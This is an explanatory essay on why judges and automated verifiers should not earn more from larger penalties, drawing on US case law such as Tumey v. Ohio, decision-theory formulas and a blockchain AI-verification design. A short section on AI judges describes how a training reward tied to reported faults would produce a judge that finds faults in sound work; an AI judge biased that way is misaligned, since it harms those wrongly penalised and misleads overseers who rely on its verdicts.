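# How to pay adjudicators: why a judge or automated verifier should not earn more from a larger penalty

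## What an adjudicator is and how its pay can depend on the penalty

An adjudicator decides whether someone has committed a fault and how serious it is. Judges and arbitrators are adjudicators, and so are some programs that check the work of other programs. An adjudicator should not earn more from a larger penalty. A magistrate who keeps a tenth of every fine earns nothing from an acquittal, and earns more from a conviction when the offence is more serious. The same is true of a program that checks the work of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) and keeps a tenth of any deposit the agent forfeits.

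John Adams made this complaint about human judges in October 1765, in *Instructions of the Town of Braintree on the Stamp Act*. He objected to the courts of admiralty, where a single judge sat without a jury and decided both the law and the facts. Adams had heard that this judge took commissions on all condemnations, which were rulings that seized property was forfeit. The judge was therefore, Adams wrote, "under a pecuniary Temptation always against the Subject", since such a commission never tempts a judge to acquit. Adams also complained of the "prodigious Penalties" in the new Act. The two grievances compound each other, because when a judge takes a commission, a legislature that raises the penalties also raises his pay without changing his terms of employment.

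The automated version uses deposits. In some blockchain systems (shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain), a participant must post a deposit as a guarantee of good conduct before doing paid work. If the participant is found at fault, the system takes part or all of the deposit, which is called slashing. It can then burn the money, so that nobody receives it, or give it to someone.

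*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service of this type for running AI models. An operator runs a model at a client's request and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. Anyone who doubts the answer may file a challenge. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request, and each member votes on whether the new answer exactly matches the old one. If the operator loses, the challenger receives a fraction α of the slashed deposit and the verifiers a fraction β, and the system may burn the remainder or send it to a treasury. If the verifiers uphold the operator, there is no slashed deposit to share, so they take a commission on condemnations, in the terms of Adams's complaint.

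### Accuser, adjudicator, accused and recipient

Any system of penalties has four roles, which people often confuse. The accuser alleges a fault and brings evidence, the adjudicator decides the case, and the accused stands to lose the penalty. The recipient, who receives the penalty money, is the easiest to overlook because it is often a treasury or fund that takes no part in the hearing. In EigenAI, the challenger is the accuser, the verifiers are the adjudicators and the operator is the accused. The challenger, the verifiers and perhaps the treasury are the recipients, so the challenger and the verifiers each hold two roles.

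The harm from an overlap depends on which roles are combined. An accuser who is also a recipient has a reason to bring many accusations, including weak ones, but someone else still has to believe them. Courts have long tolerated this overlap. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction partly because the judge earned a fee only when he convicted, but it accepted that a legislature may offer informers a percentage of what the state recovers. An adjudicator who is also a recipient can do more harm, because the person who is supposed to reject weak accusations earns money by accepting them.

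Letting an accuser adjudicate is risky even when no money changes hands, because the accuser has to judge an allegation they made publicly. An accused party who adjudicates would be biased towards leniency. The least obvious overlap is when the accused also receives part of the penalty. For example, an EigenAI operator that expects a challenge could secretly file one against itself from a second account. It would then recover the challenger's fraction, α, of its own deposit, so an α of one half would halve the penalty it actually paid.

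An adjudicator can have a stake in the penalty without receiving any of the money personally, since even a judge who would never take a bribe may care a good deal about whether the court can pay its clerks. The newsroom Type Investigations (2024) reported that part of the fines and fees that Louisiana judges impose goes into funds the judges control. They have wide discretion to spend the money on court operations, and have used it for staff salaries and law library subscriptions, but also for luxury cars and rooms at the Ritz-Carlton. In *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a magistrate had a conflict of interest when setting bail, because bail brought in fees for his court and he helped to allocate them.

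### Whether there was fault, and how severe it was

An adjudicator usually makes two decisions, and pay can distort either. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the judge first had to decide whether the defendant was guilty and, if so, set a fine between a legal minimum and maximum.

The first decision depends on an evidence threshold, the probability of guilt above which the adjudicator finds fault. An adjudicator who gains from findings of fault has a reason to lower this threshold, and a lower threshold produces more false findings, in which people who committed no fault are found at fault. The second decision depends on severity, which sets the size of the penalty. An adjudicator who sets severity too high harms people who did commit a fault by penalizing them too much.

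Inflated severity is probably harder to catch than a wrongful finding of fault. Someone wrongly found at fault may be able to produce evidence of innocence, but someone who did commit the fault can only argue that it was less serious than the adjudicator decided, and reasonable people disagree about how serious a fault is.

The two decisions also interact, because an adjudicator whose pay rises with the penalty gains most from finding fault when the likely penalty is largest. The adjudicator therefore has the strongest incentive to find against the people with the most to lose, even though under most legal systems adjudicators should take the greatest care in those cases.

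Some adjudicators decide only fault or only the penalty. A jury, for example, may decide guilt and leave the sentence to a judge. In EigenAI, as Alves and colleagues describe it, a governance process sets the slashing fractions in advance, and the verifiers vote only on whether two answers match. The verifiers receive a share of the penalty but do not set its size in a given case, so the share can distort only the finding of fault. Evaluating a pay scheme therefore requires knowing both what it rewards and which decisions the adjudicator controls.

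### What each form of pay rewards

A penalty share is a fixed fraction of the penalty, as with Adams's admiralty judge. A conviction fee is a fixed sum that the adjudicator receives only on finding fault, whatever the size of the penalty. A flat fee is a fixed sum per case, whatever the decision, and a salary does not depend on individual cases. The table shows what a magistrate would earn from one case under each form, using illustrative amounts.

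| Form of pay | No fault found | Fine of $100 | Fine of $1,000 | Decisions it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty share of 10% | $0 | $10 | $100 | Finding fault, and calling it severe |
| Conviction fee of $12 | $0 | $12 | $12 | Finding fault |
| Flat fee of $12 | $12 | $12 | $12 | Neither |
| Salary | No change | No change | No change | Neither |

In the penalty-share row, the magistrate gains $10 by convicting and a further $90 by choosing the heavier fine. In the conviction-fee row, the magistrate still gains by convicting but earns nothing extra for a heavier fine. Ohio's lawyers used this point to defend the fee in *Tumey*, arguing that the judge earned the same whether he imposed the maximum fine or the minimum. That was a good response to the charge that the fee encouraged larger fines, but it did not address the incentive to convict on thin evidence.

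For petty offences, a modest fee per conviction can give a magistrate a stronger incentive to convict than a percentage of the penalty would. In a case that can end only in acquittal or a $100 fine, a magistrate who convicts earns $12 under the conviction fee in the table, but only $10 under the penalty share.

An adjudicator's financial incentive depends on the difference in pay between outcomes, not on total pay. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that minor courts in Virginia received half the usual fee when they acquitted. If the usual fee were $12, such a court would get $6 for an acquittal and $12 for a conviction. This is equivalent to a flat fee of $6 plus another $6 for convicting, so the temptation to convict is half what it would be if the court were paid the $12 only for convictions.

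An adjudicator who earns a flat fee or a salary is paid the same whatever the penalty. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, reprinted online by Bibliomania) that court fees would pose no more risk of corruption than a ban on fees, provided that rules set them precisely and a cashier distributed them among the judges only after the case was over. He thought the delay might also make the judges more diligent. American government went further and replaced most fees with salaries between 1780 and 1940. Ariens (2014), in a review of Nicholas Parrillo's *Against the Profit Motive*, traces this change across fields as different as criminal prosecution and land titles.

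An adjudicator paid a flat fee per case still earns more by hearing more cases. In *Brown v. Vance*, Judge Wisdom considered a challenge to Mississippi's fee system for justices of the peace, which paid them regardless of outcome. The plaintiffs conceded that the statutes were constitutional on their face but still challenged the system. An adjudicator who is paid by the case has a reason to please whoever brings the cases, and in criminal matters that is the accuser. So "neither" in the table applies only to a case that has already arrived and doesn't cover the incentive to attract more cases.

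### How the bias works without dishonesty

These concerns apply even to honest adjudicators. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that there were doubtless mayors whom a small fee would never sway. It still asked whether the procedure held out "a possible temptation to the average man" on the bench, one that might lead him to convict on less proof than the law requires. An average, sincere adjudicator can end up finding too much fault in at least three ways.

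A share of the penalty can influence a magistrate's verdicts in doubtful cases. A magistrate who is sure the accused is innocent would have to lie to convict, and most will not, but one who thinks the evidence falls just short of the required standard only has to interpret one ambiguous witness a little less charitably. In experiments on bribery, people who stood to gain persuaded themselves that the weaker performer in a contest deserved to win, or that another participant had cheated and could fairly be harmed, which suggests how easily this happens. How far the threshold for conviction moves depends on the size of the share and of the penalty, but the effect will be concentrated in close cases, where no single decision looks wrong.

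Pay can also bias how a verifier searches for evidence. Suppose a test wrongly signals a fault in 10 of every 100 innocent cases, and repeated tests err independently. A verifier who runs it once will, on average, wrongly find 10 in 100 innocent parties at fault. Now suppose the verifier accepts any signal of fault at once but, in an effort to be thorough, repeats the test after a clear result, up to three tests in all. An innocent party's chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so about 27 in 100 are wrongly found at fault. If the verifier instead repeated the test only after a signal of fault, and found fault only when all three tests signaled it, the figure would be 1 in 1,000. Both procedures use only genuine test results, but they differ in when the verifier feels sure enough to stop, and pay can influence that.

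EigenAI's design leaves much less room for this, because a repeated run is meant to produce exactly the same answer. Alves and colleagues report no mismatches in 10,000 runs on one type of graphics chip. But they also report that answers from two different generations of chip never matched exactly, and that faulty memory caused discrepancies in testing until they made sure error correction was switched on. The protocol therefore fixes the chip type and requires error correction. An innocent mismatch is still possible, though, and a verifier who earns a share of the deposit has little reason to check for faulty memory before voting.

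The last route can make a bench harsher even if every judge on it decides exactly as he would have on a salary. Under a penalty share, adjudicators who readily find fault earn more than those who hesitate, so the hesitant ones are more likely to leave or never apply. The appointing body may add to the effect if it also receives part of the money. Adams pointed out that the admiralty judge held office "only during Pleasure", meaning that the Crown could dismiss him at will. Software can be selected in the same way. If one version of a verification program votes for slashing more often and earns more, the people who run verifiers have a reason to install it, whether or not they know why it pays better.

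### AI judges and training rewards

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict or a score on another system's work. Some verdicts decide who gets money. For example, Alves and colleagues list judging prediction markets as one use of their system. In these markets, people bet on future events and someone has to declare what happened. An AI judge usually has no bank account of its own, so a share of the penalty goes to its operator and influences the operator's choice of model, instructions and settings.

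A training reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to each of a model's outputs. The procedure then adjusts the model so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. No money is involved, and the model need not want anything. If the number is higher when an AI judge reports a fault, and higher still when it calls the fault severe, training will tend to produce a judge that reports more faults and more severe ones, including in work that has none. Such a reward works like a share of the penalty. Its effect is more like selecting harsh judges than tempting an undecided one, except that a training run can repeat the selection many thousands of times.

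## Calculate how far a share of the penalty shifts the decision

How far a penalty share moves a verdict depends on how much the adjudicator earns by finding fault and how much they mind being wrong. A short formula combines the two.

### The evidence threshold

Suppose an adjudicator believes that the accused is guilty with probability p. The adjudicator loses a by wrongly finding fault and b by wrongly acquitting. These losses, such as remorse, a reversal on appeal or a damaged reputation, are rarely monetary, but they are expressed in dollars so that they can be compared with pay. The adjudicator also earns kS for finding fault, where S is the penalty and k is the adjudicator's share of it.

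The expected payoff from finding fault is kS − (1 − p)a, because 1 − p is the chance that the accused is innocent. The expected payoff from acquitting is −pb. Finding fault is therefore the better choice when

kS − (1 − p)a > −pb

and collecting the terms in p gives the evidence threshold:

p > (a − kS) / (a + b)

Without a share, the threshold is a / (a + b). Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the same expression for a judge who has no personal stake and wants only to minimize the expected harm from injustice. A penalty share lowers this threshold by kS / (a + b). Doubling either the share or the penalty doubles the drop, and the drop is smaller for an adjudicator who minds mistakes more. With a conviction fee, a fixed sum replaces kS. A flat fee doesn't change the threshold.

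No magistrate has to do this sum on the bench for the formula to apply, since pay can sway an honest adjudicator unnoticed.

### One hundred cases

In this example, 100 people are accused and 20 of them are guilty. Each case carries a penalty of $10,000, and the adjudicator puts the cost of either mistake at $1,000. The evidence is strong against 60% of the guilty, mixed against 20% and weak against 20%. It is strong against 5% of the innocent, mixed against 35% and weak against 60%. The adjudicator can see the grade of the evidence but not who is guilty.

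| Evidence | Guilty people | Innocent people | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 4 | 28 | 0.125 |
| Weak | 4 | 48 | 0.08 |

An adjudicator with no share of the penalty has a threshold of 0.5 and fines only the 16 people in the top row. Even this adjudicator fines four innocent people, because the threshold limits the doubt in each case but doesn't determine the total number of mistakes. The next table shows what happens as the share rises.

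| Penalty share | Threshold | Fines on guilty people | Fines on innocent people | Adjudicator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | $0 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 12 | 4 | $8,000 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 16 | 32 | $38,400 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 80 | $100,000 |

At 5% the threshold halves, but no decision changes because no case has a probability of guilt between 0.25 and 0.5. At 8% the adjudicator starts to fine people on mixed evidence. If the adjudicator still required strong evidence, the 8% share would bring in $12,800, and the lower standard triples that. The 32 extra fines bring in $25,600 but add $24,000 in expected regret over mistakes, so the adjudicator is $1,600 better off. Those fines also take a total of $280,000 from 28 more innocent people.

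The number of innocent people fined rises in jumps as the share grows. Mixed evidence becomes sufficient for a fine when the share passes 7.5%, and weak evidence when it passes about 8.5%, so raising the share by about one percentage point can increase the number from 4 to 80. Real evidence comes in more than three grades, so the rise would be smoother in practice, but a regulator who tried a 5% share and saw no harm would still have learned little about an 8% share.

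The regulator would also have learned little about how a 5% share would affect decisions in another court. If 40 of the 100 accused there were guilty, mixed evidence would imply a 28% chance of guilt, which is above the 25% threshold for an adjudicator with a 5% share. That adjudicator would fine 24 innocent people, while one without a share would fine three.

Prejudice can make an adjudicator accept weak evidence, just as pay does. *Whose Bias?* (2021) presents an economic model of a defendant, an investigator and a decision-maker. In the model, preferring to convict and overestimating guilt both lower the decision-maker's threshold for conviction, which is always bad for the defendant. In the example, an adjudicator who keeps 8% of the penalty and knows that 20 of the accused are guilty makes the same decisions as one who keeps nothing and believes that 69 are guilty.

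In the same model, investigators know that the decision-maker is biased, so they know they need less evidence for a conviction. A prosecutor who can win on mixed evidence has little reason to look for the witness who would settle the matter. The example of 100 cases holds the evidence fixed, so it probably understates the harm. According to *Whose Bias?*, biased investigators can be even worse for an innocent defendant, because they may investigate too much.

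### What happens to deterrence

A penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes a person more likely to be fined. In the example, the fine is $10,000. Without a share, a guilty person has a 60% chance of being fined and an innocent person has a 5% chance. Cheating therefore raises the chance by 55 percentage points and adds $5,500 to the expected fine. With an 8% share, the chances are 80% and 40%, so cheating adds only $4,000. With a 10% share, everyone is fined whether or not they cheated, so cheating adds nothing.

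An 8% share therefore makes cheating worthwhile for anyone who stands to gain between $4,000 and $5,500 from it, even though the adjudicator now catches more cheats. In the standard economic theory of law enforcement, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). The 8% share raises a guilty person's chance of a fine by 20 percentage points and an innocent person's by 35, so the gap between the two chances shrinks by 15 points. People who feel losses more keenly than gains may react more strongly to wrongful fines than this arithmetic implies.

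Lando, a professor of law and economics at Copenhagen Business School, disputes the standard theory. Someone who decides against robbing a bank runs no risk of being convicted of that robbery, because it never happened. He may still be convicted of someone else's crime, but that risk exists whether or not he robs the bank. Lando concludes that convicting the wrong person need not weaken deterrence, and that the standard theory is only partly right about courts that misjudge what the defendant did.

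His objection applies to the example, because 5% and 40% are an innocent person's chances of a fine once accused. Suppose the 80 innocent people accused come from 4,000 who behaved well, and the 20 guilty people come from 40 who cheated. Without a share, a cheat has a 30% chance of a fine and an honest person has a 0.1% chance. With an 8% share, those chances rise to 40% and 0.8%. The gap widens from about 30 points to about 39, so the biased adjudicator deters more cheating than the unbiased one.

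Lost deterrence is therefore a strong argument against penalty shares only where honest people face judgment about as often as cheats do. This happens when a verifier checks every job an AI agent completes. Accusers who earn a reward for each successful accusation also push a system towards it by bringing weak ones. In other settings, the main argument against the share has to be that innocent people pay penalties.

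Some honest people will also avoid the activity. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) models this chilling effect in politicians, doctors and civil servants, who may avoid risky but worthwhile choices because a court might later mistake bad luck for bad intentions. If an adjudicator judged every job in the example, an honest worker could expect to lose $500 per job if the adjudicator got no share of the penalty, and $4,000 if the adjudicator got 8%. A worker who would otherwise make $3,000 from a job would take it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

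### What happens when the penalty grows

The figures so far treat a and b as fixed, which means the adjudicator takes the least care over the largest penalties. With an 8% share, the threshold is 0.46 for a penalty of $1,000, close to the unbiased 0.5. It falls to 0.1 at $10,000 and reaches zero at $12,500.

That may be unfair to conscientious adjudicators, who presumably feel worse about wrongly taking $100,000 from someone than about wrongly taking $1,000. In Kuvalekar and colleagues' model, which includes this effect, the court gains an amount equal to the punishment when it punishes someone who acted from a bad motive, and loses L times the punishment when it punishes someone who did not. Such a court should punish when the probability of a bad motive exceeds L / (1 + L), whatever the size of the punishment. In the 100-case example, the equivalent assumption is that a and b are each a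 tenth of the penalty. The threshold is then 0.5 without a share and 0.1 with an 8% share, whether the penalty is $1,000 or $1 million. Under this assumption, the share leads adjudicators to take too little care over every penalty, but no less over large penalties than small ones.

Günther argues that only the harm of a false finding should grow with the penalty, because a heavier punishment makes a false finding more unjust, while a wrongful acquittal imposes no punishment. He calls the ratio of the harm of a false finding to the harm of a wrongful acquittal s, which gives a threshold of s / (s + 1) for convicting. As an illustration, he counts each three years in prison as one unit of severity. A 30-year sentence for murder then has an s of 10, and the judge should be about 91% sure before convicting.

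The table compares the three assumptions for a penalty of $100,000. For a penalty of $10,000, all three give a threshold of 0.5 without a share and 0.1 with an 8% share.

| As the penalty grows | Threshold without a share | Threshold with an 8% share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cost grows | 0.5 | Zero: everyone pays |
| Both costs grow in proportion | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only the cost of a false finding grows | 0.91 | 0.18 |

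In the last row, the adjudicator should convict only when nearly certain of guilt, but instead convicts someone who is probably innocent. Günther's assumption is disputable because he deliberately leaves out the public benefit of deterring or locking up dangerous people. If that benefit counts, freeing a murderer is worse than freeing a shoplifter, and the answer moves back towards the middle row.

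Under all three assumptions, the adjudicator stops acquitting anyone once kS reaches a. For example, a verifier that would keep 10% of a $1 million deposit earns $100,000 by finding fault, so it will acquit even an obviously innocent operator only if a false finding would cost it more than $100,000.

### How much a share inflates severity

An adjudicator who also decides how serious the fault was can earn more by exaggerating. Let t be the true severity and x the severity the adjudicator declares, and suppose that each unit of declared severity adds k to the adjudicator's pay. Suppose also that misstating severity costs the adjudicator c times the square of the error, since a small exaggeration is easy to defend and a large one is embarrassing. The adjudicator chooses x to maximize

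kx − c(x − t)²

At the best choice, one more unit of severity adds as much to pay as it adds to the cost, so k = 2c(x − t). Rearranging gives

x = t + k / (2c)

The adjudicator declares a severity k / (2c) above the true one. If they are unsure of the true severity, they declare k / (2c) above their best estimate.

If we measure severity in thousands of dollars of penalty, an 8% share pays the adjudicator $80 per unit. If c is $10, the excess is 80 / 20, or four units, so everyone at fault pays $4,000 too much. Someone who deserved a $10,000 fine pays $14,000, and someone who deserved $2,000 pays $6,000. Because the excess is the same in dollars for everyone, it is proportionally largest for people whose faults were minor.

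Severity is more sensitive to pay than the finding of fault is. A 5% share changed no verdicts in the 100 cases, but any share, however small, inflates severity, because exaggerating the penalty by the first dollar raises the adjudicator's pay and has almost no downside. A training reward that rises with the severity an AI judge reports also inflates severity, however slightly the reward rises.

The two biases also reinforce each other. An adjudicator who finds fault in a $10,000 case and declares it a $14,000 case earns $1,120, less a misstatement cost of $160. That leaves $960, compared with $800 for declaring the true severity. The larger payment lowers the evidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.02, which is low enough to admit weak evidence, so the same 8% share now leads to 100 fines instead of 48.

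In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) derive the same expression for a marketplace operator who runs an auction and can overstate the bids. Higher reported bids bring in more revenue, but the operator's reputation suffers in proportion to the square of the overstatement. The operator's best overstatement is the extra revenue per unit of overstatement divided by twice the weight on reputation. The result is similar for other smooth loss functions when the stake is small. The distortion grows with the reward for exaggerating and shrinks as the loss from an error curves more steeply.

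The assumption of a squared cost matters here. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that an operator who pays the same price for every unit of misstatement, including the first, may have no reason to misstate anything. By the same logic, an adjudicator who earned $80 per unit and lost $100 per unit of error would declare the true severity if they knew it. But severity is usually a matter of judgment, and with these amounts, an adjudicator unsure of the true figure would do best to declare a severity that has a 90% chance of being too high. Every such declaration would be within the range of honest opinion, but the penalties would be far too heavy on average.

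### An expert with a stake in the decision

An adjudicator with a penalty share is rewarded both for accuracy and for the consequences of the verdict. Boutilier (2011) studies this combination in general in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the probability of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

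Economists usually encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which bases a forecaster's payment on the forecast and the outcome so that reporting the probability they believe maximizes their expected payment. Suppose that under the mayor's rule, a misreport costs the forecaster an expected $1,000 times the square of the gap between the report and the belief, and that the forecaster gets a $40 kickback if the report exceeds the mayor's threshold of 0.5. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 loses an expected $10 by reporting just over 0.5, but gains $40. The forecaster profits from misreporting any belief between 0.3 and 0.5, and does best to report honestly outside that range.

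Boutilier proves that a payment rule keeps such an expert truthful only if it equals a proper scoring rule minus the expert's stake in whatever decision follows. The mayor would have to deduct $40 whenever she rented the hall. For an adjudicator with a penalty share, the theorem requires deducting kS for every finding of fault, which cancels the share. The theorem is more useful in practice when the stake comes from elsewhere, as with the Louisiana judges whose courts spent part of the fines they imposed.

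A deduction is only as accurate as the estimate of the stake. If the mayor thinks the kickback is $30 and deducts that, a stake of $10 remains, and the forecaster will still misreport any belief between 0.4 and 0.5. The deduction removes three-quarters of the stake but only halves the range of beliefs that the forecaster misreports. Boutilier shows that when the decision-maker knows each stake only to within some margin, no deduction can guarantee a truthful report, although the expert's gain from misreporting can't exceed twice that margin. He advises choosing experts whose interests are small or match the decision-maker's, because compensating an expert with a large opposing interest can cost as much as the interest is worth.

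### Why not subtract a known bias?

If every adjudicator exaggerates by k / (2c), an overseer might leave the pay unchanged and subtract k / (2c) from every penalty. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this works when the cost of inaccuracy is quadratic and the reward rises linearly with the report, because everyone's report then shifts by the same amount and "a single published constant" is enough to correct them all.

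For yes-or-no decisions, an overseer who knows the stake can move the threshold and leave the reports uncorrected. If the mayor rents the hall only when the forecast is at least 0.7, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 would lose exactly $40 by claiming 0.7, which cancels the kickback. Anyone with a higher belief will claim 0.7 or more, and anyone with a lower belief won't. The mayor therefore makes the right decision every time, even though many of the forecasts she hears are false.

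An adjudicator's severity finding can't be handled this way, because it sets how much the person at fault pays rather than only opening or closing a gate. Lovén and Tarkoma treat reports that feed into a price as a separate category, in which "a shift in the report is a shift in money" and someone has to correct the number itself.

To correct for this shift, the overseer needs to know c, which is how much an adjudicator minds being inaccurate, and nobody can observe that. With an 8% share, an adjudicator whose c is $10 adds $4,000 to each penalty, while a more scrupulous colleague whose c is $40 adds $1,000. If the overseer takes $4,000 off every penalty, the people who appear before the scrupulous adjudicator pay $3,000 too little. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme, which assumes that the overseer knows how much an AI agent values permission to act relative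 to accuracy. An error in estimating that ratio makes their threshold less accurate.

Subtraction can also fail if the adjudicator cares about the fine that someone finally pays, because they will raise the number they announce to offset the deduction. If they want a fine of $14,000 in a $10,000 case, they will declare $18,000 once the overseer starts subtracting $4,000. Subtraction works if the adjudicator cares instead about the accuracy of the number they announce, perhaps because other judges will read it.

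An overseer often can't correct a finding of fault by subtracting the bias from it. In the 100 cases, the adjudicator with an 8% share hands down 48 identical verdicts, 16 on strong evidence and 32 on mixed evidence. An overseer who sees only the verdicts can't tell which ones rest on strong evidence. Discounting every fine would still make 32 innocent people pay something, and it would also make cheating cheaper.

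A legal maximum hides excess severity in a similar way. Suppose the law caps the penalty at $12,000 and the adjudicator would otherwise add $4,000. Everyone who deserved a penalty between $8,000 and $12,000 receives the maximum. If the overseer subtracts $4,000, they all pay $8,000, including the worst offenders, who deserved $12,000. If the overseer subtracts nothing, those who deserved $8,000 pay 50% more than they should, and an auditor who checks for penalties above the limit will find none.

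## Trace the penalty money to the person who decides

An overseer can rarely correct for an adjudicator's share of the penalty afterwards, so it is safer to find that share and remove it. Judges have objected to such stakes for centuries. The English judge Edward Coke ruled in *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610) that a judge could not take part of a fine as his pay, as the Fifth Circuit recounts in *Caliste v. Cantrell*. English law was more lenient about other conflicts of interest, and in 1668 a judge could still hear a case that involved his brother-in-law.

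Modern adjudicators seldom take a share of the penalty so openly, and the money often reaches them through a budget or an election. You can look for every route by asking five questions about one adjudicator and one typical case.

1. Does the adjudicator receive anything after finding fault that they would not receive after an acquittal? The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a fee in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927).
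2. Does the adjudicator's pay rise with the size of the penalty? Coke forbade this in *Dr. Bonham's Case*.
3. Does any of the money go into a budget that the adjudicator manages or depends on? The U.S. Supreme Court answered this for a village mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972).
4. Does anyone who can reappoint the adjudicator, help them win an election or send them more work gain from the decision? The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) is the leading case.
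5. Would the decision make something the adjudicator already owns more valuable? The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986) concerned a judge's own lawsuit.

Statutes, ordinances and budgets are more likely than the adjudicator's contract to show where the penalty money goes. Court costs and surcharges need tracing separately from the fine, because they often go to different places.

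### The mayor's fee and the village's fines

In 1920 Ohio passed a Prohibition law that let the mayor of any village try liquor cases from anywhere in the county, without a jury. The village of North College Hill had 1,104 residents, while its county, which included Cincinnati, had more than half a million. The village's mayor, Pugh, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor in another village, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid the fine and costs. Prisoners at the time earned a credit of 60 cents a day, so working off the fine alone would have taken 167 days.

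Half of each fine went to the state and half to the village. A village ordinance also promised the prosecutor 10% of the fine, and offered 15% to deputy marshals and 15% to detectives for securing evidence. The mayor kept $12 in costs, which only convicted defendants paid. Between May 11 and December 31, 1923, the court collected more than $20,000 in fines. The U.S. Supreme Court listed who received money from these cases:

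| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| State of Ohio | $8,992.50 |
| Village, for general use | $4,471.25 |
| Village safety fund | $2,697.25 |
| Deputy marshals, detectives and other employees | $2,697.75 |
| Prosecutor | $1,796.50 |
| Mayor Pugh, on top of his salary | $696.35 |

At $12 each, Pugh's fees represent about 58 convictions.

The Court reversed Tumey's conviction for two reasons. Pugh had a direct personal interest in convicting, and as the village's chief executive he had an official motive to convict and "to graduate the fine" to help its finances. Neither reason required proof that Pugh had been unfair. Under the Court's "possible temptation" test, a procedure denies due process if it could lead an ordinary person serving as judge to convict on too little proof or to favor the state. Ohio argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine, but the Court held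 that Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

Pugh received $12 for each conviction, whatever the fine. The village's half of the fine, however, ranged from $50 for the minimum fine to $500 for the first-offence maximum of $1,000. Only the village's interest gave him a reason to impose a heavier fine, and he received none of that money.

The money still seems to have mattered to Pugh. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the ordinance, he answered that he would keep running the liquor court if the village needed the money, but not otherwise.

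The Court left an exception for sums too small to matter. It cited an old South Carolina case in which a Charleston judge could impose a $20 fine even though he, like many thousands of other residents, benefited from the city's income.

Half a century later, the Court considered whether $5 was too small to matter. Georgia paid its justices of the peace $5 for each search warrant they issued and nothing for each one they refused. One justice testified that he had issued some 10,000 arrest or search warrants since the start of 1973, that he depended on the fees for his living, and that the $5 had entered his mind when he was deciding, which he called "only human nature". Georgia's highest court thought the sum negligible, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Connally v. Georgia* (1977) and held that a warrant he had issued violated the defendant's rights. The rule therefore also covers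 an official who makes only one of the decisions that lead to a penalty, such as whether to issue a search warrant.

### When the fines pay for the adjudicator's employer

In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), a year after *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction from a different mayor's court. The mayor of Xenia, Ohio, had fined Dugan $1,000 for possessing liquor. Half of such fines went to the city treasury, which also paid the mayor's salary. But he received the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and his colleagues on the five-member city commission set the amount. He also had no executive duties, because a city manager ran the city. The Court held that the mayor's connection to the money was too remote to suggest bias.

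The mayor of Monroeville took no fee either, but he was responsible for the village's finances. He fined a motorist named Ward $50 for each of two traffic offences, and the money went to the village. From 1964 to 1968, his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year. When a new state law threatened this income, the village hired a management consultant. The village's police chief testified that he charged people under village ordinances instead of state law whenever he had the choice. Fines under the ordinances went to the village, while fines in state cases went to the county.

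The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a mayor might become "partisan to maintain the high level of contribution" from his court. Two justices dissented because he had no direct financial stake and they were unwilling to assume that mayors would often break their oaths.

Neither mayor earned more by convicting, and the fines went into a public treasury in both cases. But if he had acquitted everyone, Monroeville's mayor would have had to replace more than a third of the village's income or explain the cuts to voters, while Xenia's mayor could have left most of that problem to the city manager and the other four commissioners.

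The *Dugan* opinion gives no figure for Xenia's reliance on fines, so it leaves open what happens when a city depends heavily on them but its judge does not run the city. Four people convicted of traffic or property-code violations in Doraville, Georgia, raised a version of this question, arguing that the city relied heavily on fines and fees and that it paid the judge, the prosecutor and the police. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them in 2022. Judge Brasher wrote in *Hilda Brucker v. City of Doraville* that such reliance "may be unwise", but the court did not find it unconstitutional. The Justice Department (2022) supported plaintiffs in a suit against the town of Brookside, Alabama, arguing that they had a valid claim that the town's judge, attorney and police all had significant financial and institutional interests in enforcing its code.

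Agencies can also depend on penalties. Under a federal law that the Court considered in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), penalties for child labor went back to the agency that enforced the rules. One of its regional officials assessed $103,000 against a restaurant company, including an $84,500 surcharge for willful violations. An administrative law judge, whose office had a separate budget, agreed that the company had broken the rules but not that it had done so willfully. He removed the surcharge, which left a penalty of $18,500. The two disagreed only about severity, which is the kind of disagreement to expect when one side gains from larger penalties, though one case can't show that money caused it.

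The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement unanimously, mainly because the regional official was an accuser. He heard no witnesses, and if the company objected, he had to prove his case to the administrative law judge. His stake was also slight. Penalties came to less than 1% of the agency's budget, and each year the agency returned more money to the Treasury than it collected in penalties. In 1977, the only year regional offices received any of the penalty money, the agency divided it according to what they had spent on enforcement, so an inflated penalty would not have increased an office's allocation.

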